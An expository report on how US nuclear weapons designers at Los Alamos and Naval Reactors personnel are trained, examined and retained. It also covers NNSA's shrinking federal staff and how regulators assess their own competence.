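As long as the moratorium on nuclear testing holds, new weapons designers will learn their job without seeing their designs tested in a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos has replaced part of the old training with a long formal course, but it is harder to replace the experience of designing a weapon and then finding out whether it works.

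### Three generations of designers

*A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, traces how the training of weapons designers changed, drawing on his fieldwork among weapons scientists. In a 2008 interview with Helen Caldicott, he said he had lived at a weapons site for two years, in three houses, with people who worked at the laboratory.

Gusterson described three periods in the training of weapons designers. At wartime Los Alamos and for some years afterwards, people learned informally because they were still inventing the field. During the Cold War, a young physicist served a longer apprenticeship beside senior designers and proved himself through nuclear tests. After 1992, training became longer and more formal, but it no longer led to a test. Gusterson called this "involution", a term Clifford Geertz had used for Javanese rice farming, in which people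 worked the same land in ever more intricate ways for little extra gain.

The careers of three Los Alamos physicists fit the later part of this history. John Richter arrived in 1958 and attached himself to one or two designers. He told Fialka that you worked for them "until you didn't need them anymore". He had his first test in 1962, at 29. Joyce Guzik came as a doctoral student in 1987 and worked as an apprentice designer on some of the last tests, according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). In about 2000, Charles Nakhleh was 33 and still a student on the laboratory's course, with no prospect of a test when he finished.

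Gusterson's account is good evidence of how designers learned and what they thought of it, but it can't show whether the latest generation is less able. He had no security clearance, so he could not watch classified work, and there are no new test results to compare with the old ones. The effect of the test ban is also hard to separate from that of working in a mature field. In *Designed for death*, Gusterson told Caldicott that even before 1992 designers devoted themselves to tweaking old designs, making weapons smaller and lighter. Their scope for new ideas might have kept shrinking even if testing had continued.

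### The TITANS course

Los Alamos started the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS) in October 1996. Around 2000, it admitted a dozen people every two years, each with a security clearance and a doctorate in physics or another relevant science. *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) describes a class of 10 to 15 from the divisions that design weapons and write the simulation codes. The students include engineers, chemists and materials scientists as well as physicists, and none arrives knowing all the fields that weapons physics draws on.

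The course lasts three years and takes up to 20 hours a week. McAlpine found that students had a very heavy workload because they had to earn 12 credits in classes and 9 for thesis research on top of their normal duties.

Much of the teaching concerns the simulation codes. Guzik, who is now one of the three deans, wants students to estimate the answer before they run a simulation and to check the result against a short hand calculation. "So often, we run the simulation and assume it is right," she told Laird. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, has a similar worry about powerful models. According to MacInnes, she told an audience in 2026 that "technical humility" was one of the most important competencies at her laboratory.

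In the final year, each student picks a problem that a weapon has now or might develop, writes a thesis on it and defends it before a panel, which passes or fails the student. The course's early teachers included Richter, who was also writing one of the textbooks. John Scott, who leads the theoretical design division, also teaches.

Scott recently tried online materials in one of his classes. Gibson (2026) reports in *Transforming learning* that Scott and his students liked the change, and that the laboratory will extend it to every TITANS class and later add recorded lectures. Students can already submit classified homework electronically, so nobody has to track and lock up paper. These changes save time, but there is no sign yet that they shorten the 5 to 10 years that physicist Leslie Sherrill says people need to become truly productive in weapons design.

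In 1999 the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, usually called the Chiles Commission, noted that nobody had critically assessed the TITANS curriculum or decided how to measure its success. Laird and Gibson give no pass rate and do not compare graduates with colleagues who learned only on the job. The best public sign of the course's success is that Nakhleh now leads the laboratory's whole weapons program, but he might have done as well without the course.

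TITANS is also small. IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In* puts the theoretical design division's staff at 220. At its intake around the year 2000, which averaged six people a year, the course would need 37 years to train that many people, and some of its students belong to another division. Either the intake has grown or many of the division's staff learn the work in other ways.

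Livermore had no equivalent course in 1999. The Chiles Commission found only one other formal program for young scientists and engineers, Sandia's two-year introduction for new staff, which had just taken its first twelve people. Miller describes Livermore's laser fusion facility as a training ground where scientists learn to solve problems that span several disciplines and to question their assumptions. That suggests a heavier reliance on learning through experiments, though experiments and formal courses are compatible.

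### How many designers still have test experience

Fialka reported around 2000 that only some 50 people in the country both knew how to make a nuclear weapon and remembered from experience what had made tests succeed. The latest public number appears to come from Thomas D'Agostino, who headed NNSA from 2007 to 2013. Brannen reports in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* that D'Agostino put the number of scientists with weapons-testing experience in the "mid- to low teens", and that all of those who had designed and tested weapons were due to retire within about five years.

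That forecast was somewhat too early, because Guzik was still teaching in 2025. Grant wrote in 2021 that very few people who had worked directly on tests remained at Los Alamos. The number depends heavily on what counts as test experience, because many of the long-serving staff in McAlpine's 2015 figures were engineers or programmers who had contributed to tests without being responsible for a design.

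### Why students need real assignments

Merri Wood-Schultz, the lead designer of six nuclear tests, told Grant that testing gave her work "a solid bottom line". The test result, rather than her boss, determined whether she had done a good job. A panel of senior colleagues decides whether a TITANS thesis is good enough, so a student could pass despite a mistaken belief that the panel shares.

The Chiles Commission saw this problem and accepted that the laboratories would have to rely entirely on expert review. It recommended reviewers who had test experience, came from both design laboratories, and had no connection to the work under review. That was sensible advice in 1999, but a few years from now there may be no such reviewers left.

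Real assignments restore some of the outside check and teach things that are hard to teach in a lecture. Guzik once watched Wood-Schultz oversee the assembly of a device before a test and learned that a designer can't stand by passively. Wood-Schultz told younger colleagues about questions she had thought were "dumb" until they led an engineer to notice a mistake. McAlpine's interviewees at Los Alamos thought people gained most from joint projects, in which each specialist learns what limits other divisions or the factory impose. Managers there wanted new engineers to take on real projects with steadily more responsibility.

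Subcritical experiments are one source of such work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) says it uses its experimental data partly to check designers' judgment and train their successors. Candace Joggerst, who designs the first stage of nuclear weapons, was also the designer for one of the laboratory's subcritical experiments in Nevada. Very few people can have that role, since the laboratory says hundreds work on each experiment.

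For most of the period since 1992, the largest assignments were refurbishments of old warheads. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, argued that these did not fully exercise a designer's skills (Harvey and Tabirian, *Former DoD Official*, 2015). He gave the example of the B61-12 bomb, for which Sandia's engineers faced the real challenge of developing new electrical systems, while the Los Alamos team only had to assess whether the original components had aged or needed repair. An NNSA spokeswoman agreed that refurbishments alone could not maintain the skills, but said that some were harder than others and that experiments would help maintain them.

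The newer warheads require more of their designers. Miller compares refurbished weapons to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. The W87-1, for land-based missiles, and the W93, for submarines, are closer to new models, though he says the designs now under consideration are still within the range explored by past tests. Hoagland, an NNSA official, told senators that in October 2024 Los Alamos made the first W87-1 plutonium pit to meet stockpile standards. Gibson calls the W93 the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. One of its engineers, Dominic Simone, joined the laboratory after serving in the Navy and had never worked on weapons design before.

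Designing warheads is much better practice for beginners than inspecting old parts, but the military intends to deploy the warheads they practice on. A team with a delivery date also has good reason to choose the cautious option, even when a bolder one would teach it more.

Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defense act for fiscal year 2016, partly to give weapons designers practice. The law tells NNSA to keep exercising every capability needed to conceive, design, develop, certify, produce and deploy a nuclear weapon. It also aims to pass skills and direct experience from older designers and engineers to new ones. Teams can build prototypes and flight-test them without nuclear explosions, and the prototypes need not lead to a deployed weapon. Harvey had proposed something similar a few months earlier, with teams going beyond paper studies to build some hardware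 while avoiding the cost of full development.

In principle this solves the problem with the W93, because a team can try a difficult design and fail without leaving the Navy with a bad warhead. It is unclear how much practice designers have had under the program. Scheber (2025) still wanted more experimental work so that inexperienced designers could "push the limits of design". His paper comes from the institute that published Schneider's case for resuming nuclear tests, but many supporters of stewardship would agree with him on this point.

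### What the Chiles Commission got right

Members of the Chiles Commission visited the weapons sites, held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 people and spoke privately with at least 100. They also sent a survey to 10,700 workers and received 5,733 replies. Because answering was voluntary, unhappy workers may have been more likely to reply. This bias would not affect the commission's central concern, which came from age and hiring records.

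Those records implied that the weapons complex would lose 60% to 150% more of its staff to retirement each year than the wider economy. The commissioners did not think the program was in crisis in 1999. They warned of a "crisis of talent" within 15 years unless hiring sped up, and made 12 recommendations. Several concerned people directly:

- Each site should have a long-term plan for replacing critical staff.
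- Contractors should have more freedom over pay and benefits.
- The laboratories should find ways to judge their training and their designers' competence, now that no nuclear test could do it.
- Former staff should form a paid reserve and return for a week or two each year to do real work beside current employees.

Other reviewers soon raised similar concerns. John Foster's panel on the nuclear stockpile (2001) reported "deep morale and personnel problems" to Congress. The Pentagon later ordered a follow-up to the 1999 study and again put Chiles in charge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce*. Mies (2016), a retired admiral who had co-chaired another review, told Congress that expertise had seriously eroded since the Cold War. These reviews are not fully independent, because the same few people tend to sit on them and read each other's reports.

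By 2015, near the end of the 15 years, 53% of all Los Alamos staff were over 50. McAlpine also found slightly too few mid- and late-career staff to fill leadership posts, as one would expect after the hiring pause of the 1990s. But the laboratories had continued to assess the stockpile every year, and he described their expertise as strong, though "on the precipice". The commission was right about the age gap, but "crisis" seems too strong a word for what followed, unless the laboratories' experts have lost skills in ways that only a nuclear test would reveal.

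A less prominent warning in the report proved more accurate. The commissioners feared that once large-scale hiring resumed, too few experienced people would have time to teach the recruits. Ambrose (2024), in *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*, reports that Los Alamos hired 2,500 people in 2023 alone and grew by a net 5,000 over about five years, while Livermore grew by more than 3,000. Brian Albright describes the shortage of mentors that followed at Los Alamos. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said in 2024 that he was shifting his attention from recruiting to keeping and training existing staff.

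### How contractors hire and pay

The laboratories could grow this fast partly because their staff are not civil servants. The government owns the sites and decides what work they do, but contractors run them. Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos and employs its designers, without using the federal pay scale or civil service hiring procedures. The 2025 hiring freeze and resignation offer were for federal employees, so they did not apply to Triad's staff.

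The government still covers the costs, and for a long time it controlled salaries closely. Each contract has an appendix that limits personnel costs. The Chiles Commission found this control tighter than in any comparable organization it had visited. McAlpine's pay data from Los Alamos suggest that the limits still mattered in 2015. The table shows how far average pay was above or below the market in the two parts of the weapons program he examined.

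| Grade | Engineers, first group | Scientists, first group | Scientists, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (entry) | +10.3% | −0.2% | +4.0% |
| 2 | −2.6% | −0.4% | +2.5% |
| 3 | −4.9% | −7.8% | −1.3% |
| 4 | −2.8% | −6.5% | −1.0% |
| 5 | −10.3% | −10.6% | −0.2% |

The laboratory paid beginners in the first group at or above the market rate, but their pay fell behind the market as they became more valuable. The nuclear regulator has the same problem. Pay in the second group stayed close to the market rate, and the few engineers at grade 6 earned 5% more than their peers outside the laboratory.

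Los Alamos had also replaced its traditional pension with a retirement account that employees can take with them, which made it easier to leave. McAlpine said the critical point for keeping someone was five to seven years into the job. James Peery, Sandia's director, said at the 2024 meeting where Mason also spoke that a disproportionate number of his staff left after three to seven years. A designer who leaves at that stage has had most of the training and may have only just become productive.

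NNSA has since loosened its control. Budil said at that meeting that the agency had let the laboratories raise pay mid-year for the first time and had increased their budgets for promotions. These steps toward following the commission's advice on pay took about a quarter of a century. Budil thought Livermore was well placed to recruit and keep staff, partly because of a downturn in the technology industry.

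### When the overseer shrinks

By contrast, the number of civil servants employed by NNSA itself has fallen. GAO reported in October 2026 that the agency's federal staff shrank by 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. NNSA barely hired for a year, and most of those who left chose to retire or resign. The agency also stopped its workforce planning in response to presidential directives.

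Layoffs explain little of the fall. The government dismissed some NNSA employees in February 2025 but rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals within 72 hours, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

NNSA was short of staff even at its peak. Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* reports that an internal study found the agency needed about 700 more people when it had 2,000. If that estimate still holds, the agency is now more than 900 people short.

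GAO now puts the contractor workforce at about 70,000, compared with 59,000 in its earlier audit, though the two counts may cover different groups. By the newer count, NNSA has one federal employee for every 40 contractor staff, compared with one for every 35 before. Each federal employee is responsible on average for about $14 million of the agency's $25 billion annual budget.

A small group of federal officials who understand the weapons program might oversee it better than a large group of generalists. The Chiles Commission thought that too many federal officials had overlapping duties and that a number of them lacked the technical background for their jobs. Laboratory workers complained to the commissioners that pleasing these officials had become as important as looking after the weapons. Harvey also wanted less micromanagement from headquarters, but he missed the Cold War officials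 in Albuquerque "who really understood the nuclear weapons program".

The recent cuts were not designed to produce such a group, because employees decided for themselves whether to leave. GAO found that the reductions affected nuclear engineers and contract specialists, whom NNSA needs to question a laboratory's technical claims and costs. The annual stockpile assessment is fairly well protected because the laboratory directors and Strategic Command do most of that work. Routine supervision is more vulnerable, and NNSA has already cut back its oversight of nuclear material security, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

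## How the US naval reactor program trains its own successors

The NNSA also houses the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, which provides the reactors for the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers and trains the people who run them. Every operator still qualifies on a working reactor before going to sea. Some later return to teach or examine the next group, and a few rise to lead the program.

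### What the program controls

Naval Reactors is responsible for a ship's reactor from the first research to the disposal of the radioactive remains. At the end of 2024 there were 97 operating reactors, most of them aboard 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers, according to an official overview (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Two laboratories with nearly 8,000 staff work only on naval reactors, and six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build or overhaul the ships. A small headquarters in Washington makes all major technical decisions. When a ship retires, workers remove its fuel and send the reactor compartment to Hanford for burial.

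The program also writes and enforces its own reactor safety rules, a job the NRC does for civil power plants. One organization therefore designs the reactors, trains the operators and judges whether both are safe.

The program's legal basis is an executive order that took effect on 1 February 1982, the day after its founder, Hyman Rickover, stopped running it. The order put one director in charge of both the Navy and Energy Department halves of the program for an eight-year term. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and has a say in choosing, training and assigning everyone who operates or maintains the reactors. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order stays in force until Congress changes it, so a new president can't withdraw it alone.

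### How Rickover built it

Rickover was a Navy captain and electrical engineer when he went to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn about reactors. Few senior officers thought a nuclear submarine was urgent, and the new Atomic Energy Commission doubted that one was feasible. Rickover drafted a letter supporting the idea and spent two months getting it through the Navy's offices to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, who signed it.

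Rickover then obtained posts in both the Navy and the commission. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* explains that if either one refused a request, he could answer that it was a priority for the other.

When Hyman Rickover started the naval reactor program, almost nobody knew how to build a power reactor, so he had to train his own experts. Each engineer he hired submitted a plan for 854 hours of private study in subjects such as metallurgy and physics, about a year's work at 16 hours a week. He also arranged a master's degree in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a one-year course at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge course soon produced about 100 graduates a year for the Navy, its contractors and the power companies.

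Rickover also reduced the technical risk by pursuing two reactor designs. Westinghouse developed one cooled by pressurized water, and General Electric developed one cooled by liquid metal. Engineers built a full-size prototype of the Westinghouse plant inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert, and it reached full power in June 1953. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea with the same kind of reactor in January 1955. The liquid-metal reactor ran for almost two years in a second submarine, *Seawolf*, before the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one. All later American naval reactors have used pressurized water.

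Rickover supervised his staff closely. Every night he took home carbon copies of whatever they had typed that day, including drafts. When officers protested that they could not keep track of so much, he told them it was their job to know more about their work than he did.

### Interviews with the admiral

Rickover interviewed every officer who entered the program and every civilian engineer at headquarters. His deputy manager from 1960 to 1963 later described the process in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three experienced staff members questioned each candidate separately and wrote their assessments without comparing notes. They looked for logical thinking, hard work and technical interest. They also looked for commitment to the Navy, because places on the training reactors were scarce and civil nuclear companies made attractive offers. Rickover read the assessments and then interviewed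 the candidate himself.

Bruce DeMars, a young submarine officer who later held Rickover's job, interviewed with Rickover in 1960. In his U.S. Naval Institute oral history, *DeMars, Bruce, Adm., USN*, he recalls that Rickover asked why he had done worse at submarine school than at the Naval Academy. DeMars admitted that he had played too much golf, and Rickover threw him out after about 30 seconds. The staff gave him a mathematics book and a physics book and told him to return in four months for an exam, which took about six hours. At his second interview, Rickover handed him a cigar and ordered a written report on it. DeMars wrote that it had probably been a fine cigar once and recommended better storage, and he was accepted into the program.

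The deputy manager thought Rickover made the interviews unpleasant to find people who stayed candid and clear-headed under pressure. A former submarine officer who had worked with Rickover and wrote the foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), believed the interviews served only to establish Rickover's dominance. He pointed out that the staff had already screened the candidates and that those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted.

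The evidence for the preliminary interviews is stronger. The Navy once proposed an air group commander with outstanding written evaluations as second-in-command of a nuclear carrier, but all three interviewers found him dull and poorly qualified. The deputy manager telephoned the captain who had evaluated him. The captain admitted that he had hardly observed the man and did not think much of him, and had rated him highly because he assumed that anyone in that post must be good. The deputy manager conceded that Rickover, in his own interviews, approved most of the candidates the staff favored. A real test would require knowing how the rejected candidates would have performed in the program, which they could not join.

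The director still conducts the final interview with officer candidates. Admiral William Houston told senators that he had interviewed hundreds of them in his first year in the job (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2025).

### The officer and the engineer

The program trains officers for ships and engineers for headquarters along separate paths. Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* gives the best description of both. Krahn had been an engineer at headquarters and wanted the rest of the Energy Department to learn from the program. The paper is several decades old, so some details of the engineer's path may have changed. The table combines it with the program's recent account of officer training.

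| Stage | Officer going to sea | Headquarters engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Academic standard in the early decades | Top half of the class | Top tenth of the class |
| Classroom | 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School | An introductory course within six months, then a graduate course at the Bettis laboratory |
| Work on a live reactor | 24 weeks | 3 weeks of shift work, followed by 2 weeks in a shipyard |
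| First real authority | Qualifies again aboard ship | Receives authority to sign technical decisions |
| Later tests | Engineer officer's examination; three-month course before command | Reviews by senior engineers; written and oral examinations for field posts |
| Return to the system | Instructor or examiner | Field representative, then senior manager |

DeMars took the officer's path. After Nuclear Power School in 1960, he trained on a prototype reactor in New York State and joined the crew of the missile submarine *George Washington* in 1961. A year later he returned to Nuclear Power School to teach. He served on two more nuclear submarines, taught again, took the course for future captains, and commanded the submarine *Cavalla* from 1973 to 1975. He then spent three years on the board that examines the reactor crews of the Atlantic Fleet, and became its senior member. In 1988, 28 years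 after his first interview, he became director of the program.

Today's officers train in two six-month phases, an arrangement that dates from early in the program. They first study reactor physics, thermodynamics and electrical engineering in the classroom, then move to a land-based prototype or a retired submarine moored as a training ship. There they stand watch on the live reactor under supervision and practice responding to emergencies. They also train on simulators but must still qualify on an operating reactor. According to Krahn, officers train on every watch station, including those of enlisted sailors, before they may supervise the plant.

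The first qualification takes about a year. New arrivals on a ship must then qualify again on that vessel before they can run its reactor, and drills and examinations continue there. To become head of the engineering department, an officer must pass written and oral examinations at headquarters. The course for future captains has harder examinations, and the director personally decides who passes. An officer who misses a qualification deadline leaves the program permanently.

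Krahn reported that about 10% of students failed academically, with a lower rate among officers, and that officers could be dropped only with the director's approval. By the end of 2024 the program had trained, or was training, more than 28,000 officers, 127,000 enlisted sailors and 2,300 civilians. That averages about 2,200 people a year, including nearly 400 officers, since the first *Nautilus* crew began training in 1952.

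Headquarters engineers must judge whether other people's technical proposals are sound. Working specialists from the Bettis laboratory teach most of their graduate course. For the final project, each student designs a naval reactor core that meets a set performance target and can still shut down safely with one control rod stuck.

Back at headquarters, the engineer works under review until senior staff grant signature authority, the right to approve proposals on the program's behalf. This authority comes in levels, so an engineer can begin with minor decisions. The first two to five years are effectively a trial, and engineers who do not progress must leave or move to a job they can do.

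Some of the best engineers later become field representatives, who watch over a contractor or shipyard from an office on its site. Candidates first spend one or two years as assistants at the site and pass examinations specific to it. After a successful tour, a representative can expect a senior job in Washington, so many of the people who judge contractors' proposals have seen firsthand how the contractors work.

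### Why the program does not run out of experts

Rickover trained thousands of people but seems to have avoided preparing anyone to succeed him. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, he removed each potential heir as soon as one emerged. He ran the program for more than 33 years, until the Navy's civilian leadership forced him out at 82. Since then, the eight-year term has made the handover routine. Six directors served between 1982 and January 2024, for an average of seven years each, and only one served less than six years. All six had commanded nuclear submarines, as has Houston, the current director.

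A long term matters because the job is hard to learn, even for an insider. DeMars said it took him about three of his eight years to feel he had a good grasp of it. An official on an ordinary Navy tour of three or four years would leave at about that point.

The director's two reporting lines also give the program some protection, because a manager in either the Navy or the Energy Department who wanted to weaken the training standards would have to deal with the other department. In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations. In the Energy Department, the director reports through the head of NNSA but has direct access to the secretary, guaranteed by the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section.

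Headquarters engineers keep their skills partly because they make technical decisions. Krahn contrasts the program's "technical direction" of contractors with the looser "management oversight" he saw elsewhere in the Energy Department. Naval Reactors believes its engineers must be as good as the contractors' best, or it would depend on the contractors to tell it what to do.

New ships regularly give designers difficult problems to solve. *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (Ceder, 2026) reports an order for 14 more submarines. The *Columbia* class needed a new propulsion plant with an electric drive and a reactor core meant to last more than 40 years. The Navy also intends its next battleship to be nuclear-powered, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy comes ‘full circle’ on nuclear power for next-generation battleship*.

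Reactor designers can also check their predictions against results, which weapons designers can no longer do with nuclear tests. At a facility in Idaho, scientists examine used cores and compare how they performed at sea with what the models predicted. The long-lived cores will slow this feedback. A designer who works on a 40-year core at 30 will probably have retired before anyone takes it apart. Shipyard workers will also get less practice at refueling, because ships with these cores never need new fuel.

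The last part of the system is the steady reporting of small faults. DeMars wanted a headquarters representative at each contractor's site to write to him and telephone him every week, mainly about "problems, not status". Rickover had done the same, and contractors called his representatives "Rickover's spies". When corrosion began to foul reactor valves, he held several people responsible, including the officer in charge of valves, the safety engineer and the submarine's project officer. Regular reporting gives senior staff real faults to diagnose, and a junior engineer whose report goes to the top has good reason to understand the fault first.

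### The safety record

The program's main claim is that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Its ships have traveled over 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026). Reactor-years are a better measure, because a reactor can fail while a ship is in port. The program had accumulated more than 7,600 by the end of 2024.

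That is an excellent record, but an accident count alone can't establish that the risk is negligible. If accidents happened at random, at an average rate of one in every 2,500 reactor-years, the program would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without one. With 97 reactors in operation, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years, though the true rate may be far lower.

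The claim also covers only reactors, not ships. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968 with everyone aboard. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss. They thought *Thresher* had probably flooded through a failed pipe joint, and that a protective reactor shutdown then left it without the power to drive itself to the surface.

Most of the evidence comes from the program itself. Its own staff prepared the latest exposure report for its Department of Energy sites, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), and its director approved it. The program says that nobody has received more than 5 rem of radiation in a year, now the federal limit, since 1968. Outsiders have done some checking. Johns Hopkins University studied more than 370,000 shipyard workers and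 found no cancer risk linked to radiation, and the Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbors where the ships dock. These studies are good evidence against large hidden releases, but much weaker evidence about how often crews have come close to an accident.

### Falsified logs, copied exams and people who leave

In 2007 the Navy learned that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for more than a month and falsified the log to hide it. Poor water chemistry can gradually corrode the plant. The falsification went undetected until a routine inspection near the end of a deployment. The Navy found no damage to the reactor, but it removed the captain from command and punished several members of the crew. The sailors had all passed the program's selection and training, but they still falsified the records together.

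The cheating at Charleston, South Carolina, was more serious for a system that relies on its graduates to teach. Enlisted instructors there had to pass a written examination before they could supervise the reactor on a training ship, and some were sharing the answers. In early 2014 a sailor who had been offered the answers reported the cheating. The Navy first suspected 20 to 30 people, but by August it had implicated 78 and was expelling at least 34. Admiral John Richardson, then the program's director, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

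Seven years is long enough for several groups of instructors to pass through the unit, each learning from the last that cheating was normal. Instructors can pass on bad habits in the same way as good ones. None of the program's layers of examination exposed the ring, probably because the cheats produced the satisfactory written papers that examiners expected. Oral questioning and observed drills are harder to fake. One sailor did report the offer, which shows some strength in the culture, but the program depends on candor, and that report took a long time to come.

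Retention is a more ordinary problem, which the Navy can see in its personnel counts when too few junior officers stay to run engineering departments. In 1969, Congress authorized a bonus for nuclear-trained submarine officers who extended their service. By the 2010s, some officers received around $30,000 for each additional year, and experienced enlisted operators could get as much as $100,000 for re-enlisting. Both sums are well above the NRC's average performance bonus.

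Large bonuses show that the Navy expects to lose people without them, but not how many people they retain, because many recipients would have stayed anyway. The Navy also handles promotion separately for its nuclear sailors. In August 2026, it extended a new system that ties promotion to particular posts, but left nuclear sailors on their own quota-based path (Oliverio, 2026, *Navy’s billet-based advancement shift leaves nuclear sailors on separate path*).

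Rickover's long postings once made it harder for headquarters to retain engineering officers. He thought nobody could master a nuclear post in a normal tour, so he kept them for longer. The Navy promoted officers who moved between posts, so the long stays ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned and continued as civilians, and others left the program. Houston told senators in 2025 that his specialists were in demand across the economy and that many stayed because they wanted to support national defense.

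### Which parts could another institution copy?

Admirers usually credit the program's culture, and the record since 1982 suggests that this culture did not depend on Rickover personally. But several other factors could also explain the program's success, and they have been present together for most of its history, so their effects are hard to separate.

Military discipline is probably not enough to keep naval reactors safe. The Soviet navy had discipline, a captive workforce, a single customer and a great deal of money. Its submarine K-19 lost reactor coolant in 1961, and several of the men who repaired it died of radiation sickness. In 1985 a submarine reactor exploded during refueling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, and killed ten people. Both were pressurized-water reactors, so that design does not guarantee safety either. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet Union was hurrying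 to catch up and built to lower standards, but it counts against any explanation of reactor safety that relies on rank and obedience.

Money clearly helps. Rickover would rip out finished equipment if he only suspected a fault, which few organizations could afford. DeMars half-joked that any product of real worth to the country would be late, over budget and of exquisite quality. Having a single customer makes this easier, because the Navy bears the cost of a delay but also has to operate the reactor if it is bad. Long relationships with suppliers have also helped. Krahn notes that the program awarded most of its main contracts without competition, after tough negotiation, and warned contractors early about cutbacks so that they could keep their essential experts. The drawback is that the Navy has few alternatives if a supplier performs badly.

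The career path is the hardest part for a civilian agency to copy. A submarine officer whom Rickover rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine, and sailors cannot resign when a company offers them more. A civilian agency has no such power over its staff, so it would have to keep them with pay, interesting work and a sense of purpose, and it should expect to lose more of the people it trains.

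The similarity of the reactor designs matters at least as much. Every American naval reactor since the Navy replaced *Seawolf*'s original plant has worked on the same basic principle, so an instructor who last went to sea five years ago can still teach useful things. The program's method of training its own experts depends on this continuity and would work less well in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

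Many of the program's working habits do not depend on these conditions. Any technical agency could have several specialists interview each candidate and write separate assessments before conferring. It could require engineers to pass a practical examination before they sign decisions, and rotate its best people through inspection and teaching before promoting them. It could also collect weekly reports of problems, which takes little effort, provided that senior staff read them and do not punish the people who send them. An agency outside the navy could also give a technically qualified director a long fixed term, though this would usually require legislation.

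A regulator should be more careful about copying the program's combination of roles. Naval Reactors can act quickly because it designs, operates and regulates the same reactors, but the public has to trust it to judge its own work. A regulator of private companies needs its own expertise without sharing the companies' interest in the result.

American power companies have already copied part of the naval program. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to examine one another's plants and training, and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of *Nautilus*, to run it. The plants became considerably more reliable over the following decades. Stricter NRC rules and the high cost of shutdowns may explain part of that improvement, but the institute showed that private companies would accept demanding examinations by outsiders.

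Australia is trying to copy the program more fully. Under its 2021 security agreement with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy at least three American nuclear submarines from the early 2030s. Its sailors are training at the American schools and serving on American submarines, and the first three officers finished their reactor training at Charleston in January 2024. Naval Reactors is also helping Australia build its own technical staff and regulator. Australia will be able to borrow experienced teachers for years, which a new institution in a new field could not do.

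## Checking whether an organization is still competent

Naval reactor operators have to requalify on every new ship, so the Navy regularly checks whether they can still do the job. Regulators and laboratories more often report headcount, training hours and the number of archived documents, all of which can improve while the organization becomes less competent.

### How good figures can hide a loss

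A regulator can lose expertise while its headcount, training hours and archive all hold steady or grow. Suppose ten specialists who can judge a difficult application retire, and ten graduates replace them. Headcount stays the same. If each graduate spends 300 hours in class, the training total rises by 3,000 hours. The archive also grows, because the specialists write handover notes in their last month.

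The number of people qualified for each task would be a better measure, but managers do not always have it. Golder, the NRC's personnel chief, said in May 2026 that two years earlier the agency could not have identified everyone who had completed a given technical qualification program. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* found that offices kept their records in separate systems, and that many staff relied on personal reminders to take mandatory refresher training. The auditors warned that the agency might not be able to identify all its gaps in qualified staff. In January 2026 the NRC promised automated tracking by 31 March, but in May Golder still expected it "in the coming months".

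### Comparing the skills needed with the skills held

The IAEA advises regulators to check their competence with a method called Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN). Managers list the regulator's tasks and the competences each one requires, then compare this profile with what their staff can do. The profile covers law and organization, technical disciplines, regulatory practices such as inspection, and personal skills such as communication. Managers then train or recruit people to fill the gaps. *SARCoN Introduction and Methodology* (Jubin, 2011) adds that they should review both the needs and the training periodically.

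Suppose a regulator needs two people who can lead an earthquake review, which requires level 3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Its four specialists are at levels 3, 2, 2 and 1, so it has only one person who can lead a review, a shortfall that can't be seen from the average of 2. If either specialist at level 2 rates himself one level too high, the regulator will appear to have the two leaders it needs. A manager who wants a bigger budget might instead rate people too low.

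Managers can catch inflated competence ratings by testing a sample of the staff, but this will not reveal gaps in subjects they left off the list of required competences. In 2016, foreign experts noticed that the competence profiles at Japan's nuclear regulator omitted human and organizational factors, safety culture and management systems, all of which staff needed to assess the safety documents that companies submitted.

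### Visits by foreign regulators

Those experts were in Japan for an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which the IAEA sends senior regulators to compare a country's rules and practices with international safety standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) describes a visit of just under two weeks by 19 regulators from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. The hosts had already assessed themselves and drafted a plan to fix the weaknesses they found. The visitors then interviewed staff, watched inspections and toured nuclear sites.

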